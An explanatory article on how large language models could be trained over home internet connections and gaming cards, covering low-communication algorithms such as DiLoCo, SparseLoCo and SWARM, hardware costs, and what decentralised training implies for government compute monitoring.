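# Training large AI models on poorly connected consumer hardware: feasibility, cost, and what it means for compute monitoring

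## Why large training runs need fast connections, and why monitoring relies on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that use very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training means finding good values for those numbers. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and companies do it in purpose-built data centres where very fast cables connect the chips. Since 2023, a few companies and research groups have pursued decentralised training, in which many owners pool their machines over the ordinary internet to train one model. Some of those machines are home computers with gaming graphics cards.

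Governments have a stake in this because many proposals for overseeing AI depend on compute monitoring, which means tracking chips, data centres and large training runs. Monitoring works best if the runs that matter take place somewhere an authority can find. So far they have, mostly because of how training works.

### One training step

A model learns by repeating one short procedure, often hundreds of thousands of times. The training program takes a batch of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, the model runs the tokens through its layers in order and predicts each next token. The program compares the predictions with the real text and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter, or weight, changed slightly.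 The full list of these values is the gradient. In the weight update, the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then processes the next batch with the updated weights.

The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself. No single chip could hold a large model or finish training it in a useful time, so engineers divide the work among many chips, which is why the gradient's size matters. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, describes four ways to divide the work.

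The simplest way to split training across processors is data parallelism. Several copies of the model, called replicas, each process a different share of the batch. A replica can complete its forward and backward passes alone, but all the replicas must combine their gradients before the weight update, so that each applies the same change. Otherwise their weights would diverge, and the run would produce several separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

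Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One chip computes the first few layers and passes its results to the next, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way, so data crosses every boundary between chips for every slice of the batch. Tensor parallelism divides the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer. The chips then have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, which is why developers use it only over the fastest links. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a routing step that sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so the chips have to send tokens to one another and collect the results at every layer.

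Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000. The choice of method depends on the network as much as on the chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that the Chinese company DeepSeek left tensor parallelism out of its DeepSeek-V3 run partly because its chips had slower links inside each server.

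Normally, no replica can start the next step until every replica has finished the current one, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, roughly one every three hours. It could restart from a saved copy of the model after each fault, and Avraham and colleagues note that it could recover because it owned a stable cluster with interchangeable parts. A volunteer's computer, by contrast, may disconnect and never return.

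### Measuring the size of a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is the usual measure of its size. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the sum of the FLOP per parameter per token in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the parameters that process each token. INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch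 AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

To get from the size of a run to its length, divide by the number of chips, their rated speed, and their utilisation, meaning the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training work:

time ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × rated speed × utilisation)

Slow connections affect the last term. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Data centres also face a version of this problem, because larger clusters have to move more data every second. Epoch AI estimated that, with H100-generation chips, moving data would begin to take longer than arithmetic in a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

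### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

Nvidia makes the best-known data-centre chips and the most powerful gaming cards. Its H100 is a data-centre chip from 2022. People still often count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The B200 is a later, faster data-centre chip, and the RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card.

| | H100 | B200 | RTX 5090 |
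|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) | about 990 | about 2,500 | about 210 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 186 GB | 32 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s |
| Dedicated link to neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | none |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 575 W |
| Price of one chip, 2026 | $25,000–31,000 | $30,000–50,000 | from $6,599 |
| Price per trillion FLOP per second | $25–31 | $12–20 | about $31 |

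The speeds in the table are for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that speed requires sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the entries in a matrix and that most training runs do not use. The specification database *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion for the gaming card. On speed alone, it takes nearly five RTX 5090s to match one H100. At 30 per cent utilisation, one H100 would take more than six years to perform the arithmetic of the INTELLECT-1 run, and one RTX 5090 would take about thirty.

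Memory is a harder limit, since a chip cannot work on parameters that don't fit in its memory. At 32 bits each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 2.7 terabytes. Storing them would fill 34 H100s or 84 RTX 5090s, and training needs further memory for gradients and the other values it keeps for each parameter. The model would have to be split into many more pieces to fit on gaming cards, and every extra split adds traffic between machines.

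They would also have to send that traffic over slower links. The H100 has NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between chips in the same server, which carries 900 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 does not have NVLink, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification page. Two RTX 5090s in one computer communicate through the general-purpose PCIe slot, which on the H100 carries about a seventh as much as NVLink.

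The price comparison has changed a lot in the past year or so. The RTX 5090 once sold for under $2,000, or less than $10 per trillion FLOP per second, about a third of the H100's figure. By 15 November 2026 the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found from a survey of ten countries that graphics card prices in general had risen 35 per cent in three months. Prices for data-centre chips are less certain because Nvidia does not publish them. The H100 and B200 ranges in the table come from the consultancy IntuitionLabs's round-up of third-party price guides. They are close to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip sales, which put the H100 and the very similar H200 at $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025 and a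 standalone B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. Data-centre hardware is also getting more expensive. Nvidia has told customers to expect increases of more than 15 per cent on AI systems that ship from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

A buyer who owns no hardware in late 2026 gains no price advantage from gaming cards. For the same rated speed, RTX 5090s cost about as much as H100s and roughly twice as much as B200s, and they draw about four times as much electricity as H100s. These prices cover only the chips. A data-centre buyer also pays for servers and networking, and a buyer of gaming cards also needs computers to run them. The economic case for consumer hardware depends on cards that people already own and leave idle for much of the day.

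### Fast links and home connections

Network speeds are usually given in bits, with eight bits to a byte, so NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second is 7,200 Gbit/s. Links between servers in a data centre are slower, at hundreds of Gbit/s. Home connections are much slower than both. Epoch AI takes 60 Mbit/s as a typical consumer upload speed, less than one six-thousandth of a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link. Avraham and colleagues designed their own run for hundreds of Mbit/s and set a minimum connection speed for volunteers.

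Internet connections also have much higher latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives. It is a few microseconds in a data centre and tens to hundreds of milliseconds across the internet. Latency slows training more when chips must communicate more often. In Epoch AI's simple formula for tensor parallelism, each training step incurs at least four delays per layer, or at least 480 for a model with 120 layers. At 9 microseconds each, 480 delays add about 4 milliseconds to a step. At 100 milliseconds each, they add 48 seconds, and more bandwidth would not help because these delays don't depend on message size. For this reason, Avraham and colleagues left tensor parallelism out of their internet system and used only modified forms of data and pipeline parallelism.

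Data parallelism needs far fewer messages, but each one is enormous. Epoch AI works out what would happen if home computers tried to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary data parallelism over 60 Mbit/s connections. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million tokens:

14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000 updates

For each update, a participant has to send a gradient with 671 billion entries and receive the combined result, at 32 bits per entry:

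2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

At 8 days per update, communication for 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, however fast the computers were. Even with 1 Gbit/s connections, each update would take about 12 hours and the whole run about 320 years.

Data centres avoid this delay by using thousands of fast links at once. Sending the whole gradient through a single 400 Gbit/s link would take nearly two minutes per update and most of a year for the full run, which is too slow for a commercial developer. In a data centre, each chip holds only a slice of the model and exchanges only the gradients for that slice, over its own connection, while other calculations continue.

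The 5,000-year figure is for the most naive method available and is not a forecast. It assumes that participants send every number, at full precision, after every step. It also assumes that each household's machine can hold the entire model, which no gaming computer can. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the result in proportion. By the same arithmetic, a smaller model of about 600 million parameters could synchronise in ten minutes. Since 2023 researchers have made much larger savings with low-communication algorithms, which send updates less often and in compressed form. To bring 5,000 years of communication down to three months, these algorithms would have to cut the traffic by a factor of about 20,000.

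### Multi-site, decentralised and consumer training

Press reports and policy papers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" for any training that happens in more than one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that this confuses arrangements with very different consequences for regulators, and distinguishes them by who controls the run. It uses "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant clusters, and "decentralised" for one in which a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them. "Multi-site training" is a clearer name for the first kind, because every large run is distributed over many chips.

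Frontier AI developers already train models across multiple data centres. Google did so with Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Developers do this to get enough electricity. One that cannot get 10 gigawatts in a single location may be able to get one gigawatt at each of ten locations and connect them with dedicated fibre-optic cables. The sites are still huge and have a single owner, so home internet speeds are irrelevant to them.

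In decentralised training on data-centre chips, many owners each contribute one or more servers like those cloud companies rent out. INTELLECT-1 is the standard example. Fast links still connect the chips inside each server, and only traffic between servers crosses the internet. Each participant has a lot of memory and computing power behind one connection, which makes the communication problem much easier than it is with household computers.

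Decentralised training on consumer cards requires splitting the model into pieces small enough for a gaming card and sending the traffic between them over the internet. Avraham and colleagues report the leading example, Pluralis-8B, a 2026 run that used 330 contributors' machines. Only 55 per cent of those machines used consumer cards (the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, the two top gaming cards), and the rest used workstation cards or a smaller data-centre chip.

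The term "decentralised" is also approximate. Kryś and colleagues reserve it for runs without a central coordinator, but acknowledge that no training system had fully achieved this when they wrote. In practice, the word refers to the ownership of the hardware, and a company usually still organises the run. For Pluralis-8B, an admission service run by the company decided which machines could join.

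An authority monitoring AI development can't assume that evidence about one hardware arrangement applies to another. Successful multi-site training of frontier models is weak evidence about what households could do together. A successful run on scattered H100s is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the same run would work on cards with less than half the memory and no NVLink.

### The premise of compute monitoring

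The case for compute monitoring starts from the observation that the most capable models have needed the most computing power, which comes from large numbers of expensive chips. The chips need fast links, so developers put them close together. Housing that many chips in one place takes a large building and a large electricity supply, so few organisations can afford such a site and it is hard to hide.

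Kryś and colleagues report that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and they cite forecasts of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A site that large needs permits and a grid connection. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At current H100 prices, the chips alone would cost $7.5 billion or more. A regulator interested only in the frontier would therefore have few places to look and few companies to question, and if something went wrong, it could identify the owner and order them to stop. Rules that attach legal duties to runs above a compute threshold also depend on large runs being easy to find, since someone has to be able to tell which runs exceed the threshold.

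Splitting a training run across several sites makes monitoring harder but still feasible, because ten one-gigawatt sites are easy to spot and a single company is responsible for all of them. Decentralised training is a more serious challenge because it doesn't require the chips to be close together. According to Epoch AI, many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier. It was still far behind at the end of 2025, when the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than the largest frontier models.

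Monitoring also relies on the amount of arithmetic a frontier model requires. New algorithms could remove the communication problem entirely without reducing that amount, and might increase it somewhat if they made learning less efficient. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but not how much they need, and they therefore expect chip export controls to remain relevant. Someone would still have to assemble the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s from owners willing to lend or rent them for months. But the chips could be anywhere, so a regulator that had relied on finding large buildings would need another way to find the chips or the people organising them.

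## How training can be made to communicate less

Most of the traffic counted in the 5,000-year estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is unnecessary. Replicas can synchronise every few hundred steps, send only a small part of each update, and keep training while messages are in transit.

No single algorithm handles low bandwidth, high latency, limited memory and unreliable machines all at once, so working systems combine several. Each has a drawback, usually that it needs extra memory or that replicas learn from slightly outdated information.

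### Synchronising less often

The simplest saving is to let each replica take several steps alone before it talks to the others. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed this idea for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training rule. Each of K replicas repeats the same update on its own random samples:

weights ← weights − step size × gradient

After H such steps, every replica replaces its weights with the average across all K. Setting H to 1 gives ordinary data parallelism.

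Stich proved that K replicas can still learn K times as fast as one if H, the number of steps between averages, grows no faster than √(T ÷ (K × b)), where T is the number of steps each replica takes and b is the number of samples per step. H is limited because the replicas drift apart between averages, and the proof's bound on their average squared distance from the mean grows as H². When replicas are far apart, their gradients are computed at different points, so averaging them is less useful.

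With a million steps, 16 replicas and one sample per step, the formula gives an H of 250. It leaves out constant factors, so this is a rough scale, not a recommended setting. The proof also covers only strongly convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl, and training a neural network is a non-convex problem. For non-convex problems, Stich cites a stricter limit of T^(1/4) ÷ K^(3/4), which comes to about 4 in the same example. Theory therefore offers little assurance that a language model can train for hundreds of steps between averages, and the case for doing so rests on experiments.

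Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted local SGD to language models at Google DeepMind. Their algorithm has two levels, and one full round works as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Replica i takes H inner steps on its own data and arrives at new weights, θᵢ. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
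3. It computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the round began: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them to get Δ.
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α is the outer step size and m is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by β. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new shared weight is 0.92, the average of the two replicas' values. Momentum builds up changes that recur across rounds and cancels out those that keep reversing. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimisers, and this one, Nesterov momentum, worked best.

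A pseudo-gradient has as many entries as a gradient, but replicas exchange it only once every H steps, so N steps require N ÷ H exchanges instead of N. The total delay from latency also falls by a factor of H. In the main experiment, eight replicas each took 64,000 inner steps with an H of 500, so they communicated 128 times. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, an H of 500 would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the communication time from 5,000 years to about 11.

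Longer intervals reduce quality somewhat. In a 150-million-parameter model, raising the interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 per cent. DiLoCo also needs more memory, because it stores five values per parameter instead of three. Ordinary training with Adam-type optimisers stores the weight and two running statistics, and DiLoCo adds the last shared weight and the outer momentum.

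### Communicating in the background

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the traffic still comes in bursts. At the end of each round, every replica sends its whole pseudo-gradient at once and stops training until the average comes back. The link has to be fast enough to keep the chips from sitting idle for long.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronising them on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and an H of 100, one fragment synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between synchronisations, so the total traffic is the same, but the largest single transfer is half the size. Using more fragments makes the largest transfer smaller still.

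The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the synchronised version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with the weights it has reached in the meantime:

new weights = a × local weights + (1 − a) × synchronised weights

Setting a to 1 would discard the other replicas' updates, and setting it to 0 would discard the work the replica did while waiting. A value of one half weights the two equally. As long as a transfer finishes within the allotted steps, its latency adds no training time.

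In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, this streaming method kept chips computing 95 per cent of the time over links of roughly 1 to 5 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. The streaming method can need less bandwidth as models grow, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for the transfer. The simulation left out the connections inside each site, and even 1 Gbit/s is about 17 times the typical home upload speed. The simulation's results are most relevant to a company linking several data centres.

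Background communication merges information that is already a few steps old, which can make training diverge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that overlapped communication with training but did not divide the model into fragments. With a five-step delay, training diverged after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the streaming paper. Updating the model a fragment at a time seems to be part of what keeps the delay harmless, so an engineer can't safely adopt the overlap without the fragments.

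### Slow and failing machines

In both these versions of DiLoCo, all replicas still have to reach each synchronisation together, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. Each replica runs on a group of chips called a "learner", and a central program called the "syncer" keeps the shared weights. Learners never wait for one another. They report their progress to the syncer, which collects model fragments from them, merges the fragments and sends back updates while training continues.

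The syncer proceeds once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits briefly for more learners to join. For example, if a training step takes 10 seconds and a synchronisation must finish within two steps, the syncer has 20 seconds. If the quorum takes 6 seconds to assemble and the exchange takes 4, 10 seconds remain, and the syncer can wait for part of that time without delaying any learner.

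Learners that have done more work count for more in the merge. The weight of each is

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

counted since its last update. A learner that processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps gets a weight of 12, in units of a million. One that runs at half the speed and processes 6 million tokens in 6 steps gets 6. A learner that has lost half its chips might take 12 steps but process only 6 million tokens, and its weight would be 3, since its updates rest on smaller and noisier batches.

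The team tested the design by simulating failures. If 1.2 million chips each failed once a year, one would fail every 26 seconds. At that rate, ordinary data parallelism that restarts after each fault would spend 27 per cent of its time on useful work, and a version that can continue with fewer chips would spend 58 per cent. Eight decoupled learners reached 88 per cent. The tests used thousands of real chips at most, and the team imitated the larger cluster by shrinking the batch whenever simulated chips failed.

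Chips of different types can also work together. In one experiment, learners on two kinds of TPU, Google's AI chip, differed in speed by 18 per cent, and the team added further random variation. The chips were busy 84 per cent of the time when the syncer waited for every learner, and fully busy when it used a quorum of one with the short waiting period. Without the waiting period, the syncer often merged a single learner's work, and the model was clearly worse. The system can also use spare capacity as it becomes available. When the team added up to 12 temporary learners to a base of four, the run took 62 per cent of the original time.

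These results are encouraging for anyone with unreliable or mixed data-centre hardware, but they cover only part of what volunteers would need. Home computers differ in speed by much more than a fifth. Each learner has enough memory for the full model, and the syncer runs on stable machines that someone has to provide.

### Making each message smaller

Replicas can also send less data through quantisation, which uses fewer bits per number. Gradients are normally 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, but in *Streaming DiLoCo* Douillard and colleagues sent pseudo-gradients in 4 bits, which cuts traffic by a factor of eight compared with 32-bit numbers. One bit gives the sign and the other three give the size, rounded to a power of two. The receiver converts the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

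Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In the most common form, top-k, a replica sends only the k numbers with the largest absolute values, and their positions. This can reduce communication much more than quantisation does, but a weight that needs a small change in every round might never get it.

Error feedback solves this problem. Each replica remembers what it did not send and adds it to the next update before choosing again. Suppose that a model has three weights, the desired change in every round is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), and a replica may send only one entry per round:

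| Round | Memory plus new change | Sent | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 for weight 1 | (0, −0.3, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.6, 0.4) | −0.6 for weight 2 | (0.5, 0, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.3, 0.6) | 1.0 for weight 1 | (0, −0.3, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 for weight 3 | (0.5, −0.6, 0) |

The full change over four rounds is (2.0, −1.2, 0.8). With error feedback, the replica has sent (1.5, −0.6, 0.8) and still holds the rest. Without it, the replica would have sent (2.0, 0, 0), and weights 2 and 3 would never have moved. Error feedback delays these changes instead of losing them, but the replica has to store one number per weight.

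A third kind of compression exploits patterns across a table of numbers. PowerSGD approximates a gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices and sends those instead. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 26 million entries, while two factors with 64 columns each have about 655,000 in total, or 40 times fewer. This also discards information, so engineers usually pair it with error feedback. Avraham and colleagues used PowerSGD in a run before Pluralis-8B, but it compresses ordinary gradients, which replicas must exchange at every step. On home connections, the frequent waiting became the main constraint, ahead of message size.

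Combining DiLoCo's long intervals with top-k is an obvious next step, but the straightforward combination works badly. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suspect that the outer momentum is to blame. It keeps repeating the few large entries that got through, and these come to dominate later updates. Their algorithm, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback. After H inner steps, each replica computes its pseudo-gradient Δ as usual and then updates its memory, e:

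e ← βe + Δ

message = the largest entries of e, in 2-bit form

e ← e − message

The replicas average their messages, multiply the average by the outer step size, and subtract the result from the shared weights. The decay factor β is 0.95, so old leftovers slowly fade.

The memory can replace the momentum because they are nearly the same. An entry that a replica has not sent for several rounds holds a sum of past pseudo-gradients in which older ones count for less, which is how DiLoCo defines momentum. To test this, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every round. This hardly changed the loss, whereas removing momentum altogether made it clearly worse. Sending more data can therefore do harm, because a replica that sends everything has nothing left in memory and loses the benefit of momentum.

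In their tests on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, the savings were large:

| Method | Sent by each replica per exchange | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3 per cent of entries, 2-bit | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo sent almost 900 times less data than ordinary data parallelism and ended with nearly the same loss. Each entry it sent took between 8 and 9 bits, most of which encoded the entry's position. Compressing the values further would therefore save little, and reducing them to a single bit ruined the training.

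A SparseLoCo message is about 120 times smaller than a full 32-bit pseudo-gradient. With an H of 250, the longest interval Sarfi and colleagues tried, the total reduction would be about 30,000-fold, more than the 20,000-fold needed to fit the communication in the DeepSeek-V3 example into three months. That estimate is optimistic, because longer intervals worked best with denser messages, containing at least 12.5 per cent of the entries when H was 50. Incoming traffic also grows with the number of replicas if each has to download the messages of all the others. Even so, bandwidth alone no longer rules out such a run by orders of magnitude.

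Memory still limits what home computers can train. Every method so far requires each replica's hardware to hold the whole model. At three 32-bit values per parameter, a 32 GB gaming card can hold fewer than 3 billion parameters, and DiLoCo's two extra values per parameter reduce this to 1.6 billion. Lower-precision formats and ordinary system memory can raise these limits, but not to 671 billion parameters.

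### Splitting the model across small cards

Participants have to divide a model that doesn't fit on one card, and pipeline parallelism is the most practical way to do this over slow links. Each machine holds one stage, which is a few consecutive layers. In the forward pass, it sends the next machine activations, which are lists of numbers that represent each token at that point in the model. In the backward pass, machines send equally large gradients in the other direction.

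Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) showed in *SWARM Parallelism* that this traffic becomes easier to handle as models get larger. In their simplified example, a stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends on the n² numbers in the result. Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight but the data by only four, so a chip running at the same speed needs half the bandwidth. They call this the square-cube law. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, the main computation grows with the square of the layer width and the traffic grows in proportion to the width, so doubling the width also halves the bandwidth needed per unit of work if the batch and text length stay the same.

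The same reasoning applies to latency, since a fixed delay matters less when each stage computes for longer. A faster card reduces this benefit because it finishes sooner and needs its next input earlier. The reasoning also doesn't apply to ordinary data parallelism, whose traffic grows with the number of parameters. Wider layers fill up a card's memory, so a larger model usually needs more stages. Avraham and colleagues point out that each extra stage adds another trip across the network for every piece of data.

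A fixed chain of home computers would also stop whenever one of them dropped out. In SWARM, several machines hold copies of each stage, and the system builds a new path through them for every small batch. Lightweight coordinating programs assign batches at each stage according to the machines' recent speed, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many. If a machine fails, the coordinator sends the batch to another machine with the same stage. Machines can also move from a stage with spare capacity to one that is short of it. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

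This flexibility requires extra arithmetic. In a similar system that Avraham and colleagues built, machines don't keep their intermediate results between the forward and backward passes, which saves memory and makes the machines easier to replace. They repeat the forward calculation when the backward pass arrives. This raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token, under the earlier rule, to about 8, a third more.

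#### Compressing what passes between stages

Even with the square-cube law, the traffic is too large for home connections. In Pluralis-8B, each token's activation has 5,120 numbers, so a 4,096-token sequence takes up about 671 Mbit at 32 bits per number. Sending that at 60 Mbit/s would take 11 seconds, and every sequence has to cross every boundary twice.

Top-k and similar tricks don't work well on activations, which contain little redundancy compared with gradients, and any error in them carries over into every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the error by changing the model so that its activations are easy to compress. The method in effect forces the activations into a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the activations themselves, so they can be sent as fewer numbers and recovered exactly. Similarly, a point on a flat table top can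 be described with two coordinates, and anyone who knows the position of the table can work out the third.

They can do this because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total:

activations after layer l = token and position information + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer l

If every layer's output lies in the same k-dimensional subspace, so does their sum. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the token and position information, which every machine can look up for itself. It then multiplies the remainder by a shared matrix U with k columns and sends the resulting k numbers per token. The receiver multiplies them by the transpose of U and adds the fixed part back. The same matrix compresses the gradients in the backward pass. Pluralis-8B used a k of about 51, a hundredth of 5,120, so a transfer of 671 Mbit shrinks to less than 7 Mbit and takes about a tenth of a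 second at 60 Mbit/s.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, and the receiver does recover the activations exactly, but the model's layers can write only to this small subspace. This restriction has some support, since the relevant weight matrices tend to settle into a few dominant directions during training anyway. The researchers also found that confining the whole token table to the subspace hurt performance, so part of it stays fixed and unrestricted. In their experiments, the restricted models learned as well over 80 Mbit/s links as ordinary ones did in a data centre. It is not known whether this holds for much larger models.

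#### Averaging a twentieth of the weights

Machines that hold copies of the same stage also have to keep those copies in sync. A single transformer block of Pluralis-8B has about 310 million parameters, or 10 Gbit at 32 bits each. Sending the block once takes nearly three minutes at 60 Mbit/s.

Avraham and colleagues used AsyncSPARTA, a method from *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) that builds on earlier work on sparse averaging. The machines average their weights instead of their gradients. A gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, but weights change slowly, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful. In each round, the machines average only 5 per cent of the weights, which cuts the transfer from 10 Gbit to 0.5 Gbit. In Pluralis-8B, a round began every 20 steps and each round covered a different 5 per cent, so the machines averaged each weight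 once every 400 steps.

They kept training during the exchange, and this creates a difficulty. Suppose that a weight is 1.00 when a round begins, the average across machines is 0.90, and local training has meanwhile moved the weight to 1.05. Overwriting it with 0.90 would erase the local progress. Avraham and colleagues apply only the correction:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight at the start of the round)

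This gives 1.05 + (0.90 − 1.00) = 0.95, which keeps the local change of 0.05 and moves the weight towards the group. The original method in *AsyncMesh* is more general. It keeps a running estimate of how far the weights usually move during the delay and adds this estimate to the old average.

Ajanthan and colleagues proved that averaging a random fraction p of the weights reduces the expected squared disagreement between machines by the same fraction. If p is 5 per cent, disagreement would halve in about 14 rounds if training paused. Training doesn't pause, so the proof requires a step size proportional to p to limit new disagreement. Their experiments used the normal step size, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from the experiments rather than the theorem. Because the machines' copies of the weights are never quite identical, each batch's backward pass also has to run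 on the same machines as its forward pass.

AsyncSPARTA removes both the bandwidth demand and the waiting from data parallelism, and subspace compression largely does the same for pipelines, but the latency between pipeline stages remains. With seven stages and an 80-millisecond round trip to each, network delays alone add up to over a second across the forward and backward passes. The system hides this delay by keeping many batches in progress at once, so that each machine always has work. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, developed both AsyncSPARTA and subspace compression, and most of the evidence for them comes from its own researchers.

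### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Developers then usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, and the machines that do it barely need to communicate.

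A machine that generates answers needs a copy of the current weights and a list of problems. It can then work alone and send back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes only tens of kilobytes. These machines run only forward passes, so they don't exchange gradients and need no memory for optimiser statistics. If one disconnects, the training run loses a few unfinished answers.

Generation also takes much of the time in reinforcement learning. *LlamaRL* (2025) identifies it as the main constraint on training speed, and *Laminar* (2025) reports that generating a batch of long answers takes hundreds to thousands of seconds. Sending out new weights within a data centre takes negligible time by comparison.

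Sending the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form (16 GB) over a 60 Mbit/s internet connection takes about 36 minutes. One solution is for machines to keep working during the transfer. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a decentralised reinforcement learning project, machines generated answers with weights two or more steps old while the new ones were being sent. The trainer then learns from answers written by a slightly different version of the model. Too large a gap between the two versions can make training unstable, and the system described in *RollArt* (2025) limits the age of the answers it uses.

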